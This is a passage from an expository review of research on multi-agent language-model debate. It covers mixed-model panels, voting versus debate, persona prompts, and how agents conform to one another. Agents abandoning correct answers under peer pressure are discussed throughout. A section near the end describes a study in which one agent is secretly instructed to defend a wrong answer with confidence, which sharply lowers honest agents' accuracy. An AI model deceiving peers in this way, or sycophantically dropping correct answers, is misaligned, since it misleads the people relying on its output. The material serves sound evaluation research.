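The mixed panel beat the best same-model panel once, tied once and fell short four times. Li and colleagues conclude that mixing models brings no substantial gain. That is fair, but the comparison is demanding because nobody knows which same-model panel is best until the results are in. A mixed panel usually came close to the best one without anyone having to choose a model, even when one of its members was very weak, as with the images. Mixing is therefore a useful safeguard for someone who can't test the models first, but much less useful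 when a short trial would show that one of them is far behind.

Mixing different models can also lower the score. In *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026) ran the original debate method on MMLU-Pro with copies of GPT-4o mini and got 47.6%. When they added a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score fell to 44.0%.

### Separating the mix from the debate

*ARMOR-MAD* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) includes a test that helps separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of debate. The panel has three models from different developers: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus. Each model first answers alone. If the answers agree closely enough, the program skips the debate. Otherwise the models debate for up to three rounds, stopping as soon as all three agree. The program then weights each reply by how closely its wording matches the other replies, drops any outliers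 and picks the answer with the most weight.

For comparison, Niu and Zhang took a vote over the three first answers, with no debate. They also ran a fixed debate on every question, whether or not the models disagreed.

| 200 questions each | GPT-4o-mini, vote over five answers | Three models, vote | Three models, debate on every question | Three models, debate after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
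| MATH, hardest level | 50.0% | 50.5% | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.0% | 89.0% | 96.5% |
| MMLU | 84.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 90.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.0% | 71.5% | 76.0% | 81.5% |

Mixing models without debate made almost no difference in mathematics, but it added 3.5 and 5.5 points on the two knowledge benchmarks. Debating every question raised the score on the two harder benchmarks and lowered it on the two easier ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's two rates would produce this pattern, since a group that starts out mostly right has more correct answers to lose. Debating only after a disagreement scored higher than the vote on all four benchmarks.

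Assuming that the vote started from the same first answers, we can use the reported routing rates to work out the results on the debated questions alone. On the hardest MATH problems, the models debated 166 of the 200 questions. The vote got 70 of these right and the debate 100. Debate raised the number of right answers from 65 to 85 out of 119 on MMLU-Pro, from 32 to 37 out of 50 on MMLU, and from 8 to 15 out of 21 on GSM8K.

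But the vote used three calls, while a debated question could use twelve, enough to sample each model four times. On the MATH problems, the adaptive debate used an average of 23,070 tokens per question. Each call was also limited to 1,024 generated tokens, so the first attempt at a long problem may have been cut off, and part of the gain may come from having a second chance to finish it.

The test also can't rule out that the panel's result came from its strongest member. Niu and Zhang ran their single-model baselines only with GPT-4o-mini, so DeepSeek-V3 alone might have done as well as the panel. Their comparison with same-model debate is also doubtful. In their test, a debate among copies of GPT-4o-mini scored only 64.5% on GSM8K, compared with 92.0% for a single step-by-step answer. Zhang and colleagues got 94.9% with the same debate method and model.

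Anyone reproducing the system should also check its threshold. Niu and Zhang say the system skips the debate when two of the three models agree, but they set the required share at 0.67, slightly more than two thirds. Read literally, the rule skips the debate only when all three agree. That would explain why a quarter of the MMLU questions led to a debate, since three models this accurate are unlikely to give three different answers that often.

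Liu and colleagues built a similar system with two models. If their first answers match, the system returns that answer. If not, the models criticise each other's reasoning for a few rounds, and the system stops them if they deadlock or keep swapping answers. It then passes unresolved questions to five more agents, only some of which see a summary of the debate, and takes a weighted vote. The system scored 86.3% on MMLU, against 82.8% for a version with copies of one model and 83.9% for an ordinary debate among copies of Qwen. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the mixed version scored 54.0% and the same-model version 48.0%, a difference of about 12 questions out of 198.

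When Liu and colleagues removed the debate and sent every disagreement straight to the extra agents, the MMLU score fell to 83.6%, even though this version used more than three times as many tokens. Such results in favour of debate are rare, and on GPQA removing it made no real difference (54.5%). Some of the extra agents still read the earlier answers, so neither test compares debate with a pure vote.

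The first step of this system also shows how correlated errors reduce accuracy. The two models agreed immediately on 80% of the MMLU questions, and 92% of those shared answers were right. The wrong shared answers covered about 6% of all the questions and made up nearly half of the system's mistakes. Debate could not correct them, because the system stops when the models agree. Three models do better in this respect. In the test by Niu and Zhang, only 3 of the 37 mistakes on MMLU-Pro were answers that the panel had accepted without a debate.

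### The same models with the same number of replies

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the comparison that these studies lack. They formed 80 teams of three models each from a pool of 19 small open models. Each team debated for three rounds, giving nine replies in all. The same three models also answered three times each independently and chose the final answer by vote.

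Debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%, averaged over arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and commonsense questions. The gap of 1.04 points has a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.61, and a repeat with different questions found a gap of 0.93. Debate won in 83 of 320 combinations of team and task. The comparison gave both methods the same number of replies rather than the same number of tokens, which favours debate. In the study's same-model debates, three agents used 3.4 times as many tokens as a vote with the same number of replies.

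The experiment also suggests why other studies found gains. Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds in ten of the teams. A vote over the three first answers was right 84.6% of the time. One exchange raised this to 87.2%, and further rounds changed almost nothing. So a mixed debate beats a vote over its own first answers, as it did in *ARMOR-MAD*, but has no advantage over a vote that may use as many replies as the debate.

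Variety did make discussion more productive. When the majority was wrong after the first round, mixed teams overturned it 64% of the time, compared with 43% for teams of copies of one model. But voting benefits from variety too. In 19 cases, a team of weak or middling models beat its best member's single answer by at least ten points after a debate, and the average margin was 13.5 points. In the same cases, the vote beat that member by 16.4 points.

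Some teams did better with debate. Teams of only strong models gained 0.4 points, while most other types of team did worse. Five-agent teams built from four models were about level with the vote overall, and those with two copies of the weakest model beat the vote by 2.8 points on MMLU. With this many comparisons, a few should favour debate by chance. Even so, the result for strong teams gives a little support to the idea that debate works better with better models.

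### Calling a second model without any discussion

If most of the benefit of a mixed panel comes from the vote, the models don't need to read each other's answers. Chen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues, based their ModelSwitch method on this idea. With two models and a limit of 16 answers, it works as follows.

1. The program asks the first model, preferably the stronger one, the same question eight times.
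2. If all eight answers are the same, it returns that answer and stops.
3. If there is any disagreement, it asks the second model eight times, without showing it the first model's answers.
4. It takes a weighted vote over all 16 answers. A model's votes count for more if its answers agree with each other and if it has done well on earlier questions.

The weights matter when the models differ in confidence. Suppose three models answer five times each. The first gives A three times and B twice, the second gives B three times and A twice, and the third gives C every time. A plain count gives each answer five votes, but C wins the weighted vote because the third model's answers are the most consistent.

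The method treats consistency as a sign of accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested six models on two sets of mathematics problems and found that a model was more often right when its 16 answers to a question varied less. The relationship is strong but not perfect, and ModelSwitch never checks a wrong answer that the first model repeats every time.

Stopping early saves a good deal of work. On GSM8K, the program used an average of 9.2 of its 16 answers, so the first model was unanimous on about 85% of the questions. On MMLU-Pro it used 13.4, so the first model was unanimous on only about a third. With two models and a plain vote, stopping early doesn't change the result, because the second model's eight answers could at best tie with eight identical ones from the first, and a tie would go to the first model.

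On MathBench, a collection of mathematics questions, ModelSwitch scored 79.7% with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. With the same budget of 16 answers, a vote over Gemini's answers alone scored 75.3%, and a vote over GPT-4o mini's alone scored 72.7%. This is a fair comparison, and using both models added more than four points over Gemini alone, without any exchange between them.

The best-known figure is less informative because it compares methods that used different numbers of answers. On MMLU-Pro, ModelSwitch scored 63.2% with three models, the third being Claude 3 Haiku, and a budget of 15 answers. The best single model scored 53.0% with one answer. The 10.2-point lead therefore includes whatever that model would have gained from voting over its own answers. Six group methods with the same budget as ModelSwitch scored between 44.0% and 52.6%, all below the single model's score. However,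 Chen and colleagues report that a two-model version beat voting over the better model's answers alone on this benchmark, even though the two models' scores were more than ten points apart.

The scores in this test also look generally low. GPT-4o mini, one of the models used, scored at most 53.0%. In three other studies, by Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Niu and Zhang, it scored between 61.5% and 64.8% on MMLU-Pro with a single step-by-step answer to each question. Differences in prompts, questions or scoring could explain the gap. The ranking of the methods may still hold, but 63.2% is within the range that GPT-4o mini reached alone in the other studies.

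### When a second model helps

Chen and colleagues also work out when combining two models gives the right answer to a particular question. With many samples and a plain vote, the right answer wins if the two models' probabilities of giving it add up to more than their probabilities of giving any single wrong answer.

Suppose one model gives the right answer 40% of the time, wrong answer B 45% and wrong answer C 15%. A second model also gives the right answer 40% of the time, but gives C 45% and B 15%. A majority vote over many samples from either model alone would pick a wrong answer. If the two models' samples are pooled equally, the right answer wins with 40% of the votes, against 30% each for B and C. If the second model also gave B 45% of the time, B would win the pooled vote with 45%. Pooling therefore works here only because the models favour different wrong answers, which correlated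 errors would prevent.

For a question with m options, the right answer can win only if x₁ + x₂ > 2/m, so with four options the two models must be right more than 25% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues also give a condition that is meant to guarantee success. Let y₁ and y₂ be the probabilities of each model's most common wrong answer. The condition is that

x₁ + x₂ + (y₁ − y₂) + x₁ > 1 and x₁ + x₂ − (y₁ − y₂) + x₂ > 1.

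In words, the models should be right often enough, and neither should give the same wrong answer too often. But the proof depends on an unstated assumption that the two models' most common wrong answers are different. Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time and says B 40% of the time, while the second is right 30% of the time, says B 60% and says C 10%. The two expressions come to 1.3 and 1.4, so the condition holds. Yet adding the percentages gives B 100 points and the right answer 90, so the guarantee fails. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that it is common for models to share a wrong answer in this way.

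### One model with several personas

An easier way to get different perspectives is to give copies of one model different *persona prompts*, which are instructions such as "You are a meticulous analyst" placed before the question. If these prompts led the copies to make different mistakes, a panel wouldn't need a second model.

Ferreira and colleagues tested this with 23 small open models. They drew their teams from 50 eccentric personas, including a Zen master who communicates in riddles. To measure how varied a team was, they used the model's internal representation to turn each persona's description into a vector, then calculated the determinant of the table of similarities between the vectors. For two personas with similarity s, this is 1 − s², so two near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, and two almost unrelated personas with a similarity of 0.1 score 0.99. For each model,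 the researchers searched every team of three for the most and the least varied.

Even the most varied teams did worse than ordinary debate without personas. They averaged 81.9% correct over the four automatically scored tasks, compared with 84.4% for ordinary debate, 84.8% for a vote over nine answers, and 80.4% for a single answer.

Teams with three nearly identical personas did worst, losing 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on commonsense questions compared with debate without personas. Accuracy stayed level or recovered slightly as the personas became more varied, so variety itself was not the problem. Playing any of these personas seems to make a small model somewhat less accurate, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest that three similar personas also bias the answers toward the same errors.

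More varied personas also did not produce more varied answers. In the first round, copies with near-identical personas disagreed about as often as copies with the most different ones. This is a serious problem for replacing a second model with instructions, because a vote or a debate can benefit from different personas only if they lead to different answers. Giving the copies different sampling temperatures, which control how random their word choices are, did not help either. In votes without discussion, it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

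Individual results differed widely from the averages. On arithmetic, personas cut one model's score from 96% to 54% and raised another's from 66% to 93%. Stronger models generally lost less. With the largest model tested, Llama 4 Scout, the most varied personas beat a vote by four points on MMLU and two on commonsense questions. Large models might be able to play a role without losing accuracy, though this result comes from one model and 100 questions per task. The study chose personas for their differences rather than their usefulness, and did not test sensible roles such as a specialist in the question's subject.

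### One model with several methods

Giving agents a method may be more useful than giving them a role. Li and colleagues tested DMAD, in which copies of one model each solve text questions in a different way: one reasons step by step, one starts from a more general question, and one writes a program. However, on text, DMAD scored 1.7 to 11.3 points lower than ordinary debate with all five models they tried.

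With images, DMAD did better than ordinary debate with all five, but only by 0.2 to 3 points. Part of that gain may come from having one of the three agents answer image questions directly, without step-by-step instructions, which protects the group when those instructions do harm. The harm was sometimes serious. On questions about medical images, the instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 39.6% to 14.4%. Averaged over all the image benchmarks, DMAD with GPT-4o-mini scored 44.4%, while a single direct answer scored 44.3%.

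Niu and Zhang also ran a debate in which copies of GPT-4o-mini followed different reasoning styles. On the hardest MATH problems, these copies scored 59.0%, compared with 53.5% for copies with the same instructions. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the different styles made little or no difference (66.5% against 66.5%, and 53.5% against 54.0%). It makes sense that instructions would help more in mathematics, because they can lead a model to try another approach to a problem it can solve, but they can't supply a fact it never learned. On the same MMLU questions, a simple vote among three different models scored 87.5%.

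### Dialogue inside one model's reasoning

Some models may already hold a kind of debate by themselves. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, often stop to raise a question or an objection, or to change approach. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B asked and answered their own questions, shifted between points of view and reconciled conflicting ones more often than ordinary chat models did. Their internal activity also showed a wider range of features linked to personality and expertise. Kim, Lai and colleagues argue that this conversation-like structure, and not just the longer working, helps explain why reasoning models are more accurate.

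Analysing finished transcripts can't establish that, because harder questions may produce both more self-questioning and longer work. Kim, Lai and colleagues therefore also ran training experiments. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its conversational behaviour still increased. Models they had first trained on conversation-like reasoning then improved faster. This suggests that this kind of reasoning is useful, at least during training.

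It also suggests why personas might fail where an internal dialogue succeeds. A persona prompt imposes a character unrelated to the question, whereas training for accuracy keeps the kinds of self-questioning that lead to right answers. An internal dialogue also has practical advantages over a panel, since every objection can draw on all the earlier working and nobody has to paste replies from one agent to another.

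If a single reasoning model already raises objections and reconsiders its answer, a second copy that does the same from outside has less to add. Ferreira and colleagues found that long reasoning within one model, followed by a vote over several attempts, improved accuracy more than anything else they tried. But all the parts one model plays come from the same training. If it has learned something false, every part may rely on it, and only a different model or an outside source is likely to challenge it.

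## When models in a debate give in to each other

When several models share a mistake, a different model can correct it only if it keeps its own answer while the others disagree and they then adopt that answer. Agents are supposed to change their answers in a debate, but it is hard to tell whether an agent that does so has learned something or merely given in.

### A correct minority yields

In the earlier lease example, A and B relied on the two months' notice in the main text, while C relied on the annex that raises it to three. In the next round, A repeats the clause about two months, and B writes that it agrees with A. C replies that, after considering its colleagues' analysis, it now accepts that two months are enough, so all three models agree on the wrong answer.

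Neither A nor B mentioned the annex, so C learned in that round only that two others disagreed. A good reason for C to change its answer would have addressed the annex. If the annex had covered only commercial premises, A could have pointed this out, and C could have looked up the sentence and changed its answer for a reason anyone can check. The final tally would be the same in both cases, but the transcripts would differ.

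Disagreement alone can be a good reason for a model to switch its answer. Suppose models A, B and C answer a question with two possible answers. C is right 80% of the time and A and B are each right 70% of the time, all independently. C's odds of being right start at 4 to 1, and each peer that disagrees multiplies them by 0.3/0.7. If both disagree, the odds fall to 4 × (0.3/0.7)² = 0.73, which is a 42% chance of being right. C should switch, even though it is the best of the three. If B only copied A, there is just one independent disagreement, so C has a 63% chance of being right and should keep its answer. If C were right only 60% of the time, it should switch in both cases.

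A model that changes its answer isn't necessarily being sycophantic, even when the new answer is wrong. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier chatbot research that counts any departure from a model's first response as sycophantic, which would include an agent correcting its own mistake. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao and colleagues define sycophancy in debate as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned task. This is closer to the ordinary meaning, but someone still has to decide how much agreement is excessive.

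### Changes of mind with and without peers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, counted how often models changed their answers when debating in groups of three. They used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. Some groups were copies of one model and others were mixed. Each group debated for two rounds. They compared a vote on the models' first answers with a vote on their answers after the debate.

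Debate lowered the score in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and benchmark, including all ten on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. A group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU. Even a group with a majority of strong models, two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one Mistral, fell from 82.8% to 80.8%. But some mixed groups improved, such as one GPT-4o-mini with two Llamas, which rose from 88.4% to 92.8% on GSM8K. Each score is an average over five runs of 100 questions, with a standard error of up to about four points, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

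More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither peer agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues see this as a sign of social influence, but the odds above show that a sensible agent would also be most ready to switch when no peer agrees with it. The researchers also didn't have any agents revise without seeing their peers' responses, so agents might have abandoned some of the right answers anyway.

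Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, added that control. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro separately. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, the program returned each agent to its first answer and had it answer again in three separate ways:

1. alone, with an instruction to reconsider;
2. after reading only the answers its peers had chosen;
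3. after reading their answers and their reasoning.

In the first condition, 37% of the answers changed although the agents had seen nothing new. Counting every change as conformity would have attributed all of these changes to peer influence. The rate also depends heavily on the model, ranging from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, and on the wording of the request. On another benchmark, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider.

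Hao and colleagues then looked at the 3,277 answers that had stayed the same when the agent reconsidered alone. After reading only its peers' choices, the agent switched to one of them in 960 cases, or 29%. Of these switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Another 487 answers stayed the same when the agent saw only its peers' choices but changed once it read their reasoning. More of these changes went from right to wrong (166) than from wrong to right (146).

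Agents also made some sensible changes. About half of those with a stable wrong answer had no peer with the right one to adopt. After adjustment for how many peers backed an agent's first answer, agents that read the reasoning adopted a right answer in 40% of the cases where a peer offered one, while agents that started with a right answer switched to a wrong one in 32%. But the group's decisions did not improve. Over all 4,900 questions, a vote after agents read their peers' reasoning scored 77.35%, the same as a vote after each agent reconsidered alone, and used 57% more tokens.

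This design identifies the changes that would not have happened without peers. It can't show that a model was unreasonable to adopt an answer given without reasons, because several peers choosing the same answer is some evidence, though weak, that it is correct.

### What irrelevant text does

Adding nine other replies also makes a prompt much longer, which may confuse a small model whatever the replies contain. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* by giving some agents their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, much as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did. Ten copies of a model worked for three rounds, either debating, reading this irrelevant text or revising alone. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts larger and more unusual numbers into school mathematics problems, and from five difficult subjects in MMLU.

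| Group accuracy after three rounds | Debate | Irrelevant peer text | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard MMLU | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, hard MMLU | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard MMLU | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

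The gap between the last two columns is the effect of extra text, and the gap between the first two is the effect of that text being about the question. On GSM-Hard, Ministral scored 27.6 points lower after debating than after revising alone, but irrelevant text had already lowered its score by 17 points. Its agents also agreed with each other less after debating (42%) than after revising alone (55%), which is the opposite of what conformity would produce. The drop probably came more from the agents losing track of the problem than from giving in to each other. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the irrelevant text was coherent reasoning and may have reminded the agents of useful arithmetic.

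Debate never beat revising alone in these six tests, and it did worse by a statistically significant margin in the four with Qwen and Ministral. It also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens.

Qwen's losses looked more like premature consensus. On GSM-Hard, its agents abandoned right answers at almost the same rate after debate (6.9%), irrelevant text (7.1%) and revising alone (6.2%). But debate made the agents agree more. On the hard MMLU questions, an average of 90% of agents gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 82% after revising alone. At least one of the ten copies had the right answer on 74% of these questions after debate, about the same as at the start, but on 88% after revising alone. Agents working separately found right answers that the debating group missed, although a vote did not always select them.

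A reasoning model gave a more favorable result. Ten copies of Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode scored 90% on the MMLU questions after debate, 87% after revising alone and 86% with a vote over their first answers. The copies rarely changed their answers. In the first exchange, 3.3% of all answers went from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. The test had only 100 questions, and debate did not help on GSM-Hard (72.0%, against 73.6% for revising alone). Still, the MMLU result suggests that a model that reasons at length may be better at judging when to give in.

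### What the measures of sycophancy count

Yao and colleagues had two or three agents debate for five rounds, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and measured sycophancy in three ways.

Among debates that begin with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right, the *disagreement collapse rate* is the share that do not end with everyone agreeing on the right answer. The *negative agreement rate* is how often an agent gives up a right answer during a disagreement. For the *sycophancy score*, another model, GPT-5-mini, reads the transcript and rates each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (only echoing the others).

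The collapse rate for two copies of Llama on CommonsenseQA was 86%, but the measure also counts debates that end without agreement, so it may overstate how often agents give in. If C had kept citing the annex until the last round while A and B ignored it, the debate would have counted as a collapse, even though C did what a good minority should do. Adding a judge cut the rate for two copies of Qwen from 82% to 41% and raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.7%. Part of the fall in the collapse rate follows from the definition, because a judge settles every disagreement.

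Across the CommonsenseQA setups, the sycophancy score and the negative agreement rate had a correlation of 0.90. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that agents lose right answers through superficial agreement. However, the two measures partly overlap, because GPT-5-mini is instructed to look for agents that changed their answers to match others when it assigns the sycophancy score. The score also takes into account whether an agent gave reasons of its own, which can't be determined by counting right and wrong answers. It is unclear whether GPT-5-mini can recognise a good reason, since a model can write a fluent justification for an answer it has simply copied.

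*The Cost of Consensus* has a similar problem with its "modal sycophancy rate." Bertalanič and Fortuna describe this as the chance that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the most common answer among its peers, and report values of up to 85.5% for their main models. But two of their appendices define the calculation to include every agent whose answer matches the most common one, even if it held that answer from the start. In a trial with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 95.4% in the last round, even though no agent with a right answer abandoned it in that round. A high value therefore shows that the agents agree, but they may have copied one another or all ten may have been right from the start.

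### One participant who is wrong on purpose

In the experiments described so far, the agents were trying to answer correctly. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) put an agent into groups of three and instructed it, without the other agents knowing, to defend a wrong answer. For each question, a program altered the correct result to produce a plausible wrong one. The adversary had to commit to it, justify it briefly and express no doubt.

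The main test gave Llama 3.1 70B hard problems from MATH. The third member was either another copy of Llama, an honest copy of gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI) or the same model with the adversary's instructions. All the figures below describe the honest Llama agents.

| Honest Llama agents | Third member is Llama | Honest gpt-oss-120b | Adversarial gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer in the first exchange | 12.3% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
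| Changed to a right answer | 1.3% | 27.3% | 4.4% |
| Changed to a wrong answer | 11.0% | 14.8% | 39.8% |
| Share of changes that ended in a wrong answer | 89% | 35% | 90% |
| Accuracy before the debate | 44.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Accuracy after the last round | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |

The Llama agents changed their answers about equally often whether the newcomer, gpt-oss-120b, was honest or lying. Deferring to it raised their accuracy by 27 points when it was honest and halved their accuracy when it lied. They seem to have had little ability to tell from the text whether it was lying, although anyone could have checked by redoing the mathematics.

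The study's most prominent figures are in the fourth row, which shows what Nilayam and colleagues call the harmful-revision rate. It is 89% for the ordinary panel, 35% with the honest newcomer and 90% with the adversary. The rate is the share of all changes that end in a wrong answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. It can mislead because it depends on how many changes end in a right answer. With the honest newcomer, changes to a wrong answer became slightly more common, but the rate fell because changes to a right answer increased far more. With the adversary, the rate is almost the same as for the ordinary panel, although the number of changes to a wrong answer nearly quadruples.

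This affects their advice on when to admit an unknown model. They calculate that adding a different model lowers the expected harmful-revision rate in this setting unless the chance that it is malicious exceeds 98%. But an honest model raises final accuracy by 29.3 points over the ordinary panel and a malicious one lowers it by 20.0, so the break-even point for accuracy is 29.3 / (29.3 + 20.0), or about 59%. For a group of very small models on GSM8K, switching to final accuracy lowers the break-even point from 77% to 34%.

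Stronger agents were harder to mislead. Three copies of GPT-4.1 debating each other had a final score of 74.8% on the MATH problems, and two copies debating the adversary had 74.5%. With an honest gpt-oss-120b in the debate, the final score rose to 81.4%.

Nilayam and colleagues also tested groups that already contained an adversary. They took the questions that every honest agent had answered correctly at the start and counted how often at least one of those agents was wrong at the end. With Llama, this happened on 13.6% of the questions in groups with no adversary and on 30.8% when one copy was an adversary. The rate fell to 6.1% when an honest gpt-oss-120b then replaced one of the two remaining honest Llamas. With GPT-4.1 on SciBench, a set of university science problems, the three rates were 0.4%, 7.3% and 2.6%.

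Part of this improvement comes from counting gpt-oss-120b itself among the honest agents. If it never lost a right answer and the two Llamas lost theirs independently, replacing one Llama with it would lower the figure from 30.8% to about 17%, even if the other Llama gave in as often as before. The figure fell much further, to 6.1%, so the remaining Llama probably benefited from an honest peer, though the comparison is rough because the two groups were right on somewhat different questions.

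Nilayam and colleagues tested whether agents respond to arguments or just to a confident opponent by varying the adversary's message to GPT-4.1 from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation. An honest agent lost its right answer on 7.5% of questions with the bare answer, 10.0% with the derivation, and a lower share with two intermediate versions. They conclude that the presence of a committed opponent matters more than the quality of its argument. But GPT-4.1 lost right answers on 8.7% of the questions without any adversary, so the adversary had hardly any effect, and the test doesn't settle whether the quality of its argument matters.

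### Attempts to make agents hold their ground

The simplest remedy is to tell agents that only correctness counts. Wynn and colleagues tried this with a prompt based on surveys in which paying people for correct answers reduced partisan bias. The prompt promised each agent one point for matching the true answer and none otherwise, and told it to maximise its total. The agents did not abandon significantly fewer right answers, and in many cases they abandoned more. They received no actual reward, but even a real one would not help an agent that already aims for the correct answer and treats agreement among its peers as evidence that it is wrong.

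Yao and colleagues instead varied how agreeable the agents were, using eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker", which puts accuracy first and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", which tries to please the others even if that means disregarding the facts. They tested every pairing on CommonsenseQA, including pairings with unprompted agents. With two copies of Qwen, accuracy ranged from 81.98% to 83.87%, and two peacemakers did worst. The best pairing beat the ordinary debate by only 0.25 points, no more than one would expect by chance from the best of 45 pairings.

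They recommend mixing agreeable and stubborn agents, so that the debate keeps some tension but can still reach a conclusion. The best group of three combined a peacemaker with troublemakers. But when Qwen debated Llama, the best pairing was two troublemakers, which scored 82.06%, compared with 81.00% for the ordinary debate. The evidence for avoiding very agreeable agents is therefore stronger than the evidence that a group needs one. Changing how agreeable the judge was made little difference, perhaps because a judge told to please two debaters who disagree must still choose between them.

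Hiding who wrote what removes one source of pressure. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, extended the weights from their earlier model of debate to cover this. After a disagreement between two agents, *conformity* is the chance that an agent takes its peer's answer, and *obstinacy* is the chance that it repeats its own. An agent adds a weight wₚ to the peer's answer and wₛ to its own. If its earlier weights for the two answers were αₚ and αₛ, and the new total over all answers is T, then

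conformity − obstinacy = [(αₚ − αₛ) + (wₚ − wₛ)] / T.

The first bracket is what the agent already believed, and the second is the effect of the labels "yours" and "theirs". Suppose the agent gives a weight of 6 to its own answer, 3 to its peer's and 1 to the rest. If it adds 1 for each agent, the total is 12, and it keeps its answer 58% of the time and switches to its peer's 33% of the time. If it instead adds 5 for its peer and 1 for itself, the total is 16, and it keeps its answer only 44% of the time and switches 50% of the time, even though its own evidence has not changed.

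When copies of one model disagree, they should on average switch answers as often as they keep their own, because neither side is more likely to be right. In most of the tests by Choi and colleagues, the copies switched more often than they stayed, though copies of Mistral 7B stayed more often on GSM8K. For Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, the rate of switching was 60.8 percentage points higher than the rate of staying. The gap fell to 2.4 points when the prompt presented both answers without saying which was the agent's own.

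Removing this bias may not make copies of the same model more accurate, because the answer an agent gives up is as likely to be right as the one it adopts. In a mixed panel, anonymity also has a drawback, because a weak model should give more weight to a peer with a better record, and an informative label would help it do so. Labels can also mislead. In experiments on factual questions, reasoning and moral judgments, *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that the claimed source of a belief, such as human experts, friends or other models, can influence a model more than the information the belief carries. Hiding uninformative labels would therefore help somewhat, but an agent would still see that four messages agree and could give in to the majority.

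Sending fewer messages saves tokens but has little effect on accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna let each copy of Qwen2.5-7B read two, four or nine peers. On the hard MMLU questions, the group scored 60.7%, 59.7% and 60.7% respectively, all below the 66.7% for revising alone. Agreement rose from 82% to 90% as the number of messages increased. Yao and colleagues found that agents became more sycophantic in later rounds, and suggest stopping after two or three.

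In all these debates, agents answered privately first and still gave in. Those first answers do allow a vote before the debate, and they let the program flag cases where a lone agent dropped its answer without a new argument from its peers. In the lease example, a person who saw that C had first cited an annex, and that nobody had answered the point, would know to check the annex.

Most remedies also have to prevent harmful changes of answer without suppressing beneficial ones. Hao and colleagues tried an intervention that did not use information about which answers were right. It reduced both kinds of change, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

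### Appointed and sincere dissent

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) cites Solomon Asch's classic experiments and later work by Allen and Levine, in which people went along with a unanimous majority but resisted when even one other person disagreed with it. Hao and colleagues ran a similar test by constructing the answers of four peers. GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was and 61.2% when two were, so one correct peer among four helped only a little. The comparison with Asch is loose, because his subjects could see the correct answer for themselves.

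Appointing a dissenter is one way to guarantee an ally, but appointed dissenters were less effective than sincere ones in experiments on human groups published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues. Some groups included a member who sincerely held a minority view, and others included a devil's advocate who had been told to argue for one. Sincere dissent led the other members to think more broadly and more originally, while the devil's advocate tended to prompt them to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

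Among models, the nearest equivalent of a sincere dissenter is an agent that reached a different answer by itself before reading the others' answers. An appointed dissenter is an agent whose prompt tells it to disagree. None of the debate experiments above compares the two directly. Yao's troublemakers are not appointed dissenters, because their instructions allow disagreement but don't require it. Li and colleagues tested Div-MAD, which does require one agent to contradict the other. It scored below ordinary debate, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

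The closest test of a devil's advocate is the comparison between the two versions of gpt-oss-120b. The honest version disagreed with Llama only when its own working led to a different answer, and Llama's accuracy rose to 71%. The adversary disagreed with the correct answer on every question, and Llama's accuracy fell to 22%. An ordinary devil's advocate would do less damage, since it would sometimes argue against a majority that was wrong. But whenever the majority was right, it would have to argue for something false to peers that are poor at telling false arguments from true ones.

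Nemeth's explanation may not apply to models. People respond to a dissenter's conviction and can often tell when someone is arguing a position they don't hold. Agents see only text, and an appointed dissenter can write exactly what a sincere one would. A direct test would keep the model and the argument's wording fixed and vary only whether the other agents are told the position was assigned.

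## Two advocates arguing before a judge

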